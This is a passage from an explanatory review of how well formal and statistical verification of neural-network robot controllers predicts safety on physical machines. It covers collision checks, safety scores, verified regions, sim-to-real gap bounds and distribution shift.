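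Marabou found a collision violation in 752 of the 780 networks, including every DDQN network, 256 of the Reinforce networks and 236 of the PPO networks. When the team added the loop properties, 778 networks failed at least one check. The two that passed every check were trained with PPO.

Nearly all of these networks drive into an obstacle for some input, although all of them succeeded in at least 96 percent of training episodes. Both can be true because Marabou checks every combination of readings in the range, including arrangements of obstacles that a robot might never meet, and rejects a network if a single combination fails. These rejections are more informative than the missing proofs for the two racing-car controllers, because Marabou returns the exact readings that trigger the wrong move, so the fault in the network is certain. How often a robot would encounter such readings is unknown.

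However, a network can pass even if it prefers a move that hits the obstacle, because Amir and colleagues counted a violation only when the network preferred the wrong move by a clear margin. For the collision checks, they set this margin so high that about three quarters of the decisions they sampled from ordinary driving fell below it.

The team ran rejected controllers on a physical Turtlebot and reports that they were flawed, with examples in a short video. This is evidence that the faults Marabou finds also appear on the robot. But the paper doesn't give the number of controllers or runs, and it has no robot results for the two controllers that passed, so there is nothing to compare the rejected ones with. Rejection also does little to distinguish one controller from another, since 778 of the 780 were rejected. Ten controllers picked at random would all be rejected ones about 97 percent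 of the time.

One of the two accepted controllers is much more cautious than the other. It never drives forward when an obstacle ahead is closer than 88 centimetres, while the other may do so when the obstacle is just over 42 centimetres away. Amir and colleagues note that such caution can stop a robot from reaching a target near an obstacle. A study of the accepted controllers would therefore have to record how often they reach the target as well as how often they crash.

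It is also unclear how much of the filtering required verification. A method that needs less computation, which adjusts an input step by step toward a wrong decision, found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found, though it can never prove that a property holds. This comparison of networks cannot show whether a moving robot would run into the violations that only Marabou found.

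### A safety score that stayed level while collisions rose

A test that rejects 99.7 percent of controllers is of little use for ranking them. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, instead give each controller a score between 0 and 100 percent. They compute it from recorded runs:

1. Take one recorded state and let each of the network's inputs be wrong by up to 0.01.
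2. Use a tool called POLAR to bound the forward speeds and turning rates that the network could command for any such input.
3. Combine the lowest, middle and highest speed with the lowest, middle and highest turning rate, which gives nine commands.
4. Simulate the robot's motion under each command for one control period. The state counts as safe if the robot stays more than 40 centimetres from every obstacle in all nine cases.
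5. Report the share of recorded states that count as safe.

Only the second step is a proof. He and colleagues state that the collision check tests sampled commands and that the whole procedure does not prove closed-loop safety.

They applied the score to seven training methods in a simulated arena, 10 metres square, with eight cylindrical obstacles. TD3 and TD7 have no separate safety constraint. SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO limit the average number of steps per run that the robot spends within 50 centimetres of an obstacle. WCSAC, CVaR-CPO and the team's own method, VIA, limit that number in the worst runs instead. All seven methods used networks of the same size.

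| Training method | Score, all runs | Score, successful runs only | Average cost | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.52 | 1.7% |
| TD3 | 98.4% | 98.9% | none given | 15.0% |
| RCPO | 97.4% | 98.5% | 1.17 | 4.0% |
| WCSAC | 95.6% | 97.5% | 1.79 | 12.0% |
| TD7 | 95.1% | 97.3% | none given | 12.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 94.3% | 97.4% | 3.52 | 36.0% |
| CVaR-CPO | 94.1% | 96.5% | 3.22 | 24.0% |

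Methods with higher scores tended to have fewer collisions. The rank correlation is about 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Randomly shuffling seven methods would produce a match this good only 3 or 4 times in 100.

This correlation is weak evidence that the scores pick out safer controllers, because the scores and the collision rates come from the same simulated runs and use the same 40-centimetre threshold. A run that ends in a collision will almost always contain a state or two, just before the end, from which the robot comes too close, so more collisions lower the score more or less automatically. The column for successful runs avoids this problem. With those scores, the correlation drops to 0.61, which shuffling would produce about one time in twelve. This is some evidence of a real association, but it is weak. The clearest exception is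 TD3, which had the second-highest score but crashed in 15 percent of its runs, while RCPO scored one point lower and crashed about a quarter as often.

He and colleagues argue that the score shows risks that the average cost hides. Their example is RCPO, which had the lowest cost but a lower score than VIA. VIA did crash less often, so the score ranked this pair correctly. But SAC-Lagrangian scored slightly higher than CVaR-CPO and crashed more, and the cost ranked that pair correctly. Across the five methods with a cost figure, the cost and the score each put one pair in the wrong order, and each has a rank correlation of 0.9 with the collision rate. On these figures, the cost predicted collisions as well as the score did, and computing it only requires counting steps near obstacles, whereas POLAR needs about 2.5 seconds for every state.

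The team then tested the VIA controller on a physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. Over 500 runs, the collision rate was 8.0 percent, nearly five times the simulated rate of 1.7 percent. The safety score barely changed, from 99.1 percent in simulation to 99.2 percent on the robot. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the controller keeps its safety margins in the real world, but the increase in collisions suggests that the score does not reflect whatever caused them.

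Part of the explanation is what the calculation leaves out. It allows for small errors in the network's inputs but assumes that the robot adopts the commanded speeds at once and follows them exactly. He and colleagues attribute the robot's lower success rate to the difficulties of physical deployment, including sensor noise and actuation delays. If a robot moving at half a metre per second starts a turn a fifth of a second late, it travels 10 centimetres farther toward the obstacle than the motion model predicts. If the command itself is sensible, the calculation still counts the state as safe. Wheel slip and sensor errors larger than 0.01 can have the same effect. The calculation also covers only one control period, so a robot heading into a dead end gets a good score until it has almost reached the wall.

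Averaging over states hides most of what remains. On the Jackal, 99.9 percent of the states in successful runs counted as safe, compared with 91.0 percent in runs that ended in a collision. If all runs were about equally long, 90 successful runs and 8 collisions would average out at

$$\frac{90 \times 99.9 + 8 \times 91.0}{98} \approx 99.2 \text{ percent},$$

which is the reported figure. A robot can thus crash in one run out of twelve and still score above 99 percent. For a safety decision, it would be more useful to know how many runs contain any unsafe state.

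The physical runs on the Jackal can't show whether a higher score means a safer robot, because counts have been published only for VIA. A photograph shows a baseline controller entering the 50-centimetre danger zone while VIA stays outside it, but no numbers accompany the comparison.

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) tested both a low-scoring and a high-scoring controller on a physical Turtlebot 3. It scores recorded runs against timing rules, such as one requiring the robot to return to gentle turning within 50 steps of a sharp turn. The original controller obeyed this rule in 9 percent of simulated runs, and in 36 percent after further training with a penalty for abrupt turning. On the physical robot, at half speed and in a quarter of the area, both controllers reached the goal and the retrained one took a smoother path. The abstract credits the physical test with a 27 percent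 improvement, but that number matches the difference between the two simulation results. The evidence from the physical robot is a hand-drawn path for each controller. Neither controller crashed in the demonstration, so the paths show a difference only in smoothness.

### Does a larger verified region mean a better controller?

Another possible measure of a controller's quality is the size of the region of starting states over which it passes statistical verification. Curcio and colleagues propose using this measure to judge controllers before deployment. Their training method enlarges the region step by step. It begins with a small ellipsoid of starting states in which a linear controller is provably stable, according to a linear model of the machine. A network trains on starting states from this ellipsoid and is then tested in random simulator trials. If it fails any, it trains on those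 failures and is tested again. Once it passes, the method extends the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the process, until no axis can be extended further.

By the end, the ellipsoid had grown to 6.14 times its original volume for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. The average growth per axis was about 57 percent in both cases, and the quadrotor's total is larger because it has twelve state variables while the cart-pole has four.

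To test whether size matters, Curcio and colleagues compared networks from the first and last stages of this process. They trained one version of each with random noise on the sensors and motors and one without. On the physical cart-pole, the first-stage network trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole. The one trained with noise succeeded, but was less steady than the final-stage network trained with noise. They compared the quadrotor networks in Gazebo, a second, more detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up. Neither first-stage network finished the course, and the one trained with noise crashed.

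All of these first-stage networks had passed statistical verification over a smaller region, with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 percent. Passing alone therefore did not predict success. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is "essential" for moving from simulation to the physical machine.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The paper does not give the number of runs for this comparison, and the final-stage networks had also trained for longer and on harder starts. Extra training could improve a controller and enlarge its region even if the region is not a good predictor. Comparing several networks with the same amount of training but regions of different sizes would be more informative.

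Other results in the same paper fit poorly with the idea that region size is decisive. The linear controller has a proof only for the original small ellipsoid, yet it balanced the physical cart-pole from all three starting positions. It also completed the quadrotor course in still air, although slowly, and failed only when the team switched on a powerful fan. Verification also did not distinguish the two final-stage cart-pole networks, which both had no violations over the same enlarged region. Their minimum rewards in simulation were almost identical too (448 without training noise and 445 with it). But on the physical cart without the fan, the network trained with noise settled in 58 to 85 control steps (under two seconds), while the other took 699 to 941 steps (14 to 19 seconds).

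### Verified quadrotors that crashed

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, provides a harder test of region size. The team wanted to find out how small a network can be and still control a machine safely, so they trained networks with 2 to 32 neurons in each of two hidden layers. They used four training methods. Two were conventional reinforcement learning and the evolution strategy from the earlier paper, which makes random changes to a network's weights and moves the weights in the direction of the changes that work better. The other two combined each of these with a fixed linear controller, so that the network learned only a correction to the linear controller's commands.

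For each method and control rate, Cao and colleagues chose the best verified network by giving equal weight to its minimum reward in simulation and the growth of its region. They then ran the chosen networks on the physical machines.

| Training method | Cart-pole, 50 commands/s | Cart-pole, 100 commands/s | Quadrotor, 50 and 100 commands/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | stable | stable | finished the course at both rates |
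| Evolution strategy plus linear controller | slight oscillation | sustained oscillation | crashed at both rates |
| Reinforcement learning | no verified network | severely unstable | no verified network |
| Reinforcement learning plus linear controller | persistent oscillation | stronger oscillation | no verified network |

Of these eleven verified controllers, four did their task without trouble, four oscillated, one was severely unstable and two crashed. Some of the cart-pole failures may not contradict the verification results, because an oscillating cart can stay within its safety limits. The team also verified the reinforcement-learning networks over only the original small region, and the physical cart may have started outside it, 28 centimetres from the centre, which is as far out as the equipment allows.

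The quadrotor crashes are more of a problem for the idea that a larger verified region indicates a better controller, because an engineer choosing between the two methods on their verification results would have picked the one whose drones crashed. At 50 commands per second, all five network sizes passed verification with the linear controller, compared with three of five without it. The verified regions had grown by an average of 94 percent of the possible amount with the linear controller and 82 percent without it. At 100 commands per second, the averages were much closer, at 87 and 86 percent. These averages cover all the verified networks, and the individual networks that flew may differ from them.

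Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which relies on an approximate model of the drone and cannot adapt when the model is wrong. Training included noise that averaged zero, which does not necessarily prepare a network for an error in the drone's modelled mass or thrust, because such an error pushes in the same direction at every step. The size of the verified region measures how well a controller copes with different starting states and noise in the simulated drone, but not how well it copes with a drone that obeys somewhat different equations.

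A better simulator did not solve this. In Gazebo with the manufacturer's model, the network combined with the linear controller did better than the network alone, but in the flight cage the network alone did better. This also weakens the earlier evidence about first-stage quadrotor networks, because those networks failed in Gazebo and were never flown on a real quadrotor.

### Why studies of verified controllers cannot measure discrimination

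Both papers from this group put only verified or mathematically certified controllers on hardware. This is a sensible way to avoid damaging drones, but it leaves no unverified controllers for comparison. The results can therefore show whether verified controllers behave safely, but not whether they are safer than unverified ones. Two of the four verified quadrotor controllers finished the course. Verification helped a great deal if every unverified controller would have crashed, but made no difference if half of them would have finished, and the published flights fit both possibilities equally well.

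The controllers left out of the hardware tests may well have performed respectably in them. In Curcio and colleagues' simulations, the best cart-pole network trained by reinforcement learning broke a safety limit in 2.55 percent of scenarios, so it failed verification and was never tested on the physical cart. If the failure rate on the physical cart were the same, three runs from random starts would all have stayed within the safety limits about 93 percent of the time, so a brief hardware demonstration would probably have made this network look as safe as the verified ones.

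The Turtlebot study has the opposite gap, since it reports physical results only for rejected controllers. Some robots carry a shield, a component that replaces commands it cannot show to be safe. Tests on these robots don't fill either gap, because the shield may correct the errors that would distinguish a safer controller from a less safe one.

Both kinds of prediction are easier to test when the scenarios vary and the controller stays the same. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) wrote formal descriptions of traffic scenarios and safety properties, generated test cases in simulation, and ran some of them with a real autonomous vehicle at an industrial test facility. They report that simulation can be effective at identifying cases worth running on the track, and that the gap between simulation and reality can be evaluated systematically.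 With this design, a team can run scenarios that were safe in simulation and others that were unsafe, and count how often the track result matches for each kind, without releasing a suspect controller onto a public road.

However, the answer would show only whether the simulator correctly identifies which crossings are dangerous for one particular car. It would not show which of two controllers is safer for that car, which is what an engineer choosing between them needs to know. The method is also a form of testing, not proof.

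### An experiment that would measure it

A direct test needs many controllers for the same robot, some with a proof and some without, all trained by the same algorithm. Otherwise the algorithm may explain any difference in safety, as it might for the racing cars. Every controller would make the same number of physical runs from starting states drawn at random from the set the proof covers. The people who place the robot and record the results should not know which controllers have a proof. Controllers with a known counterexample belong in a separate group from those for which the tool ran out of time, because that second group may be safe in the model.

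The team should also use a motion-capture system to measure the verified property, instead of only counting crashes as in the racing-car study. Repeating the runs in a second setting that differs from the model in a known way would show whether any advantage of the verified controllers remains.

The number of controllers matters more than the number of runs. Suppose that verified controllers are safe more often than the others by a difference $d$, and that the safe rate varies from one controller to the next with standard deviation $s$. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

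$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{d^2}$$

controllers. Among the twelve racing-car controllers in the unmodified hallway, $s$ was about 0.36. Detecting a difference of 20 percentage points with that much variation would take 52 controllers in each group. Within a single training algorithm the variation was smaller, about 0.28 on average, which brings the number down to about 32.

Amir and colleagues have published a nearly suitable pool of 780 networks, in which 24 of the 260 PPO networks passed all three collision checks. With 24 controllers in each group and the same variation as before, the experiment could detect a difference of about 23 points. However, each training run produced five of the networks, saved at different points, so some of the 24 may come from the same run and the sample may amount to fewer than 24 independent controllers. Where one network from a run passed and another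 failed, the two can also be compared as a natural pair, with the same algorithm and random seed but different amounts of training.

Finally, the analysis should compare the verification results with predictors that are easier to obtain, such as the collision rate in simulation or the average distance from obstacles. Verification could pick out the safer controllers and still add nothing to what a few hundred simulated runs would show. The fairest test is to group controllers with similar simulated collision rates and check whether, within each group, those with a proof are safer on the robot. At ten runs per controller, 64 controllers would need 640 physical runs, not many more than the 500 that He and colleagues made with a single training method.

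## How far can the world differ from the model before a proof stops holding?

No model matches a physical machine exactly, but most proofs leave some room for error because the computed reachable set stops short of the nearest unsafe state. The distance between the two is the safety margin. The machine cannot reach an unsafe state as long as it is less than this margin away from its modelled trajectory. How long it stays that close depends on the size of the modelling error and on how the closed loop responds to it.

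### How a small modelling error grows

Let $z$ be the state in the model and $x$ the state of the real machine, both with the controller in the loop and both starting from the same point:

$$\dot z = f(z), \qquad \dot x = f(x) + e(t), \qquad \|e(t)\| \le d.$$

The error $e$ is the difference between how fast the machine's state really changes and how fast the model predicts it will change from that same state. It covers every source of that difference, including a slipping wheel or a bad steering command caused by a faulty sensor reading.

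The error pushes the two trajectories apart by at most $d$ per second. Once they have separated, there is a further effect, because the model's own equations give different velocities at different states. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits this effect. It is a number for which

$$\|f(x) - f(z)\| \le L\,\|x - z\|$$

holds for every pair of states. With $L = 0.5$ per second, two states 10 centimetres apart have velocities that differ by at most 5 centimetres per second. The separation $g$ therefore grows at a rate of at most $Lg + d$, and solving this from $g(0) = 0$ gives

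$$g(t) \le \frac{d}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right),$$

where the $e$ on the right is the base of natural logarithms. The proof carries over for as long as the right-hand side is below the safety margin.

If $L = 0.5$ per second, the modelling error is $d = 0.02$ metres per second and the margin is 0.3 metres, the trajectories are at most 0.07 metres apart after 2 seconds. The bound reaches the margin at about 4.3 seconds, and at 7 seconds it is 1.28 metres, more than four times the margin. Without the exponential growth, the same error would add up to 0.14 metres in 7 seconds.

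Halving the model error $d$ extends the proof only from 4.3 seconds to 5.5, and making it last 7 seconds requires an error below 5 millimetres per second. With the original error, reducing $L$ to just under 0.2 also makes the proof last 7 seconds. Because the network is part of the loop, a smoother network tends to lower $L$, which gives some theoretical support to the idea that smoother networks cope better with an inaccurate model.

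The formula describes the worst case, in which the error always pushes in the most harmful direction. When the bound exceeds the margin, the proof no longer guarantees safety, but the machine may still be safe.

### Loops that pull trajectories together

The Lipschitz constant only limits how much two velocities differ. It ignores whether the difference drives the trajectories apart or brings them back together, and a good controller often does the latter. If the modelled loop shrinks any separation at a rate of at least $c$, then $g$ grows at a rate of at most $d - cg$, and

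$$g(t) \le \frac{d}{c}\left(1 - e^{-ct}\right) < \frac{d}{c}.$$

With $c = 0.5$ per second and the same error as before, the trajectories stay within 4 centimetres of each other, however long the machine runs.

Suppose the wheels slip on the cart that halves its distance to the wall every second, so that each second it stops up to 10 centimetres from where the model predicts. The network reads the new distance and commands half of it, which also halves the accumulated error. The gap between the real and modelled positions is therefore at most 10 centimetres after one second, 15 after two and 17.5 after three, and it would never reach 20. The proof with ten starting pieces had a margin of 17.5 centimetres, so it can just absorb this much slip over three seconds. The modelled cart stays 50 centimetres from the nearest unsafe distance, so it could tolerate nearly 29 centimetres of slip per second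 over the same period. The proof establishes a smaller tolerance because its analysis is conservative.

Many machines correct errors only in some directions. A car that steers down the middle of a hallway corrects a sideways error, but it does not correct for being 10 centimetres farther along than the model predicts. That error matters much more at a corner than on a straight stretch.

### Why overall likeness is the wrong measure

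A proof carries over to another environment only if each error stays within the bound that the proof allowed for it. How similar the two environments are overall does not matter. Different lamps and a different ceiling may make a hallway look quite unlike the one in the model, but they would not affect a car that steers by a horizontal laser scanner. The two versions of the racing-car hallway had the same shape, but the verified controllers crashed far more often in the one with exposed shiny surfaces.

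Suppose a proof for a car with 21 laser rays allows every reading to be wrong by up to 5 centimetres. The proof covers a scan in which all 21 rays are wrong by exactly 5 centimetres. It doesn't cover a scan in which 20 rays are perfect and one reads 5 metres instead of 0.75, even though that scan has far more correct readings. A low average error doesn't guarantee coverage either. If one ray is wrong by 50 centimetres and the rest are perfect, the average error is 2.4 centimetres, less than half the 5 centimetres allowed for each ray, but the proof still doesn't cover the scan.

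Widening the allowance is practical for the small errors but not for the large ones. To cover a reflected ray, the tool would have to allow for any reading from 0.75 to 5 metres. The possible steering commands would then vary so much that the reachable set would probably include a collision with a wall within a few steps.

### Conformance

The growth formula is one way to show that the real machine stays inside a slightly enlarged version of the model's reachable set. Engineers can also test this directly. A model is reachset conformant if, for every starting state and every sequence of inputs, its reachable set contains everything the real machine could do at each moment. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the machine. But nobody can compute the reachable set of a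 physical machine, so engineers can only check whether recorded runs lie inside the model's set. A single run outside the set disproves conformance, but engineers can't prove conformance in general this way, however many runs they record.

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, compare three relations between model and machine. The strictest, a simulation relation, has to match the machine's entire internal state, which is hard for a machine with many state variables. Trace conformance is looser and requires the model to be able to reproduce each measured sequence of outputs. Reachset conformance, the loosest, requires only that each measured output lie within the set of outputs the model can produce at that time, so engineers can give the model a simple internal structure. However, it transfers only those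 proven properties that depend on where the machine can be at a given time, such as collision avoidance. It can't transfer a rule such as "whenever it brakes, it stops within two seconds", because that rule connects different moments of the same run.

Testers can also search for failures of conformance. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) defines conformance by measuring how close a model's outputs are to those of its implementation, and uses existing falsification tools to find starting states and inputs that make the outputs diverge. In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test of whether two systems satisfy the same specifications with about the same probability. They applied it to a full and a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain, and to the settling times of two lane-keeping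 controllers, one of them a neural network.

The same idea can be used to build a model. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, start with ordinary equations, add uncertain terms to them, and use linear programming to make the ranges of those terms as small as possible while still enclosing every recorded run. If $p$ is the number of fitted parameters and $m$ the number of recorded runs, the expected probability that a new run also stays inside is at least

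$$1 - \frac{p}{m+1}.$$

With 10 parameters, a 95 percent guarantee requires 199 recorded runs. The new run must also be exchangeable with these, meaning that the order of all the runs makes no statistical difference.

Lützow and colleagues tried this on a car brake mounted on a test bench, with dry, wet and corroded surfaces and a range of temperatures. When they fitted ordinary models to the eight test cases separately, one constant in the pressure equation ranged from 2.2 to 4.1. A single conformant model, built from six of the cases, also enclosed the two held back. The statistical guarantee is very weak, however. The model has six uncertain terms, and even with only one fitted parameter for each, six test cases guarantee just $1 - 6/7$, or 14 percent. Lützow and colleagues say that a useful guarantee would need considerably more cases, and that these should include different braking inputs,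 since all eight runs used the same commanded pressure.

### Measuring the gap on physical robots

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) is the most complete attempt to measure the gap between simulation and reality, build it into a model and then test the result on hardware. The tests were on a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely, and on a four-legged walking robot. The paper models both robots as a "unicycle", a very simple model that has a position and a heading and moves according to a commanded forward speed and turning rate.

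1. Drive the robot to a random position, give it a random command, and compare its state one model time step later with the model's prediction.
2. Repeat this many times and take the largest difference as the bound on the gap.
3. Enlarge the model by adding a random disturbance, up to the size of the bound, at every time step.
4. Run the controller in the enlarged model in several hundred random scenarios, and adjust it until it passes statistical verification.
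5. Run the accepted controller on the robot without further tuning.

The bound's probability is calculated the same way as for failure-free trials in statistical verification. With 600 samples, the bound holds for at least 99.5 percent of all possible samples, with 95 percent confidence.

| | Wheeled robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Samples used for the bound | 600 | 100 |
| Share of samples within the bound (95% confidence) | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
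| Model time step | 0.033 s | 0.1 s |
| Obstacles in each scenario | 10 fixed, 3 moving | 5 fixed |
| Successful physical runs | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

For the wheeled robot, the bound was 0.198. This number combines metres and radians, and the robot travels less than 7 millimetres in one time step, so most of the largest errors must have been in the heading. Akella and colleagues calculated the bound from the first 600 samples and used the full set of 2,400 to confirm that it was large enough.

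Every physical run succeeded, in randomly drawn layouts that were new to the robots. This is good agreement, but there were few runs. If the true success rate were 93 percent for the wheeled robot and 74 percent for the four-legged one, perfect records like these would still occur about one time in twenty. Controllers that failed verification never ran on the robots, so the results don't show whether verification can tell safe controllers from unsafe ones. The paper doesn't describe its controllers as neural, but the procedure would work the same way for a neural controller because it doesn't use any information about the controller's internals.

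The results are better than the theory alone can explain, because the probability applies to a single time step and a run can last 200 steps. If each step independently had a 99.5 percent chance of keeping the error within the bound, only 37 percent of runs would stay within it throughout. At 97 percent per step, about one run in 400 would. An error beyond the bound does not necessarily cause a crash, however.

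The simulated disturbances are also milder than real ones because they are random and independent, so they largely cancel out. Over 200 steps, errors drawn evenly from between −1 and 1 typically add up to about 8 in either direction, while a constant error of 1 adds up to 200. Enlarging the model in this way may miss persistent errors, such as those from a wheel that is slightly too small. A proof by reachability analysis would not have this weakness, since it covers every sequence of errors within the bound, including constant ones.

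The bound holds for states and commands drawn the way the team drew them, but a controller's commands aren't random. If the controller spends most of its time making tight turns next to obstacles, and the model is least accurate in tight turns, the model's error may exceed the bound far more often than one time in 200.

### Bounds that depend on the state

A single number for the gap has to be as large as the worst error anywhere. This can waste much of the safety margin, because the effect of an error depends on when it occurs. In the earlier example with $L = 0.5$ per second, suppose the error is 0.02 metres per second for only 2 of the 7 seconds and a tenth of that for the rest. If the larger error comes first, the bound after 7 seconds is 0.88 metres, which exceeds the margin of 0.3 metres. If it comes last, the bound is 0.19 metres and the proof still holds. A proof that assumed the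 larger error throughout would have failed in both cases.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replace a single bound on the model's error with a simulation-gap function $\gamma(x,u)$, which bounds the error in each state $x$ under each command $u$. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator at a grid of states and fit a function that lies above every difference they observe. Then they add an allowance for the states between the grid points, equal to a Lipschitz constant times the grid spacing. This allowance can make up most of the bound. For the speed of a pendulum, adding it raised the constant part of the function from 0.008 to 0.05. A finer grid reduces the allowance but requires more data. Reducing the spacing from 0.011 to 0.0022 cut the largest value of this bound from 0.20 to 0.056.

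Sangeerth and colleagues then used software called SCOTS to construct controllers that satisfy a specification for every error up to $\gamma$. These controllers are not neural networks. In their tests, a pendulum had to stay within a range of angles and speeds, and a simulated TurtleBot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Controllers designed without the gap function worked in the mathematical model but failed in the simulator, where the TurtleBot hit an obstacle. Controllers designed with it succeeded, but the pendulum's controller could guarantee success from a smaller region of starting states.

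In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), Sangeerth and Jagtap represent $\gamma$ with a neural network, so nobody has to guess its form in advance. The test cases were a pendulum again and a robot whose Mecanum wheels let it move sideways. As before, the controllers failed in the simulator without the gap function and succeeded with it.

The 2024 paper describes its guarantee as 100 percent correct, but the guarantee assumes, among other things, that the simulator always responds in the same way to the same command from the same state. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap tested a controller based on the 2024 method in Gazebo, a simulator with random variation in its sensors and motors. Of 1,000 runs from the same starting state, 44 ended in a collision. The guarantee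 did not apply because the random variation violated the assumption of identical responses, not because of an error in its mathematics.

The new method averages 1,000 simulator responses for each state and command, and bounds the difference between that average and the model. With this bound, none of 1,000 runs hit an obstacle. However, the formal guarantee (95.95 percent for the TurtleBot and 93.8 percent for the pendulum) covers only the average trajectory over many runs. If individual runs stray 40 centimetres to either side of the average path, some can hit an obstacle that the average path clears by 30 centimetres. The 1,000 safe runs are therefore stronger evidence of safety than the theorem, at least for that starting state.

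The published TurtleBot bounds are also hard to interpret. They allow an error of about 11 centimetres per time step of 0.01 seconds, in which the robot can move at most 1 centimetre. If errors that large always pushed the robot in the same direction, no controller could resist them. The paper omits the details of how SCOTS used the bounds, so it is unclear what the controller is guaranteed to withstand.

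All three studies measure the gap between a simple model and a better simulator. They assume the simulator is close to reality and leave tests with real-world data to future work. Akella and colleagues used a cruder bound, but they measured it on real robots.

### Guarantees under distribution shift

Statistical methods describe the same problem in terms of probabilities. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) defines distribution shift as the difference between the distribution of trajectories in the training environment, often a simulator, and the distribution where the machine will operate. If engineers can bound this shift, they can adjust a guarantee from simulated trials to allow for it.

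One simple measure of shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Call it $r$. If a set contains a simulated trajectory with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, it contains a real one with probability at least

$$1 - \epsilon - r.$$

A set must contain 98 percent of simulated trajectories to guarantee that it contains 95 percent of real ones under a shift of up to 3 percentage points. If the shift could reach 5 points, the set would have to contain every simulated trajectory.

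In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) learn a simple deterministic model from sampled trajectories, compute its reachable set, and enlarge that set enough to cover both the model's errors and the shift to the real system. They calculate the enlargement with robust conformal inference, which extends the method of ranking past errors that Geng and colleagues applied to the racing car. The robust version allows for a limited difference between new and recorded runs by choosing a larger error from the ranking as its limit.

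Someone still has to set the limit on the shift, and getting it wrong can be serious. The verified racing-car controllers had crash rates of 10 percent in the covered hallway and 36 percent in the unmodified one. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the total variation distance between the two was at least 26 percentage points. A limit estimated in the covered hallway would have been badly wrong in the unmodified one.

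### A gap measured in one place

All these methods depend on the gap staying as it was when measured. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, tested whether it does, using one simulator and one four-legged robot in four places. The robot trotted under a conventional controller. It had to reach a commanded speed without overshooting too far, then hold that speed within a tolerance for one second. Each trial's score was the distance between the robot's speed and the limit at the worst moment, with negative values for failures. The gap was the largest expected difference between the simulator's score and the robot's across all commanded speeds. A search algorithm used earlier results to choose the next speed to test.

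The gap was smallest in the laboratory, at 0.105, and largest on a stone ramp of about 4 degrees, at 0.127. The gaps on grass and on a patch of sand were within 0.003 of each other, which was the tolerance of the search. The laboratory measurement would have understated the gap on the ramp by about a sixth. If a controller's lowest score in the simulator is 0.115, it passes by 0.010 after subtracting the laboratory gap, but subtracting the ramp gap gives −0.012, so the guarantee no longer holds.

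The actual controller did worse, with a lowest simulated score of 0.014, a narrow pass. Akella and colleagues combined that score with a gap between simulation and reality measured in the laboratory, and predicted that the real robot could score as low as −0.091 there. Its worst run scored −0.045, a failure that the simulator alone would not have predicted.

A difference of a sixth also understates how much the laboratory and the outdoors differed. The robot's worst laboratory run only missed its target speed, but outdoors the robot failed by slipping, twice catastrophically. The score measures only forward speed, so a gap in it is a poor guide to the risk of falling over. A useful measure of the gap has to capture the failures that matter, and those may change from one surface to the next.

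Akella and colleagues think the laboratory failure was probably due to the battery, which lost voltage as it discharged and left the motors too weak to reach the highest speed. If so, the gap changed over time in a single place, and a measurement taken with a full battery would have understated the gap an hour later.

Lützow and colleagues state that after such a change, engineers can enlarge the uncertain ranges by a margin based on judgement and repeat the safety analysis, but they have no statistical guarantee until they have collected enough new data. Engineers can instead measure again in every new place. For the four-legged robot in the obstacle courses, that would mean another 100 samples for a bound that holds 97 percent of the time. Both remedies require someone to notice that conditions have changed, which is easy when a robot moves from a laboratory to a ramp but much harder when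 its battery runs down.

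## Does a proof about the network alone make the system safe?

A closed-loop proof can fail on a physical machine because its model of the machine is inaccurate, and a network-only proof doesn't model the machine at all. Engineers often choose the properties for a network-only proof because they sound sensible for the task, but a network can satisfy all of them and still cause a collision. For some machines, though, a separate proof about the machine can supply a property that guarantees safety if the network satisfies it.

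### Sensible properties of a collision-avoidance network

Clavière and colleagues analysed ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that is the usual test case. The original design looks up each command in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore proposed replacing the tables with 45 neural networks that approximate them and take up about 3 megabytes, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Once a second, the system selects a network according to its previous command and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. That network commands either no turn or a left or right turn, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

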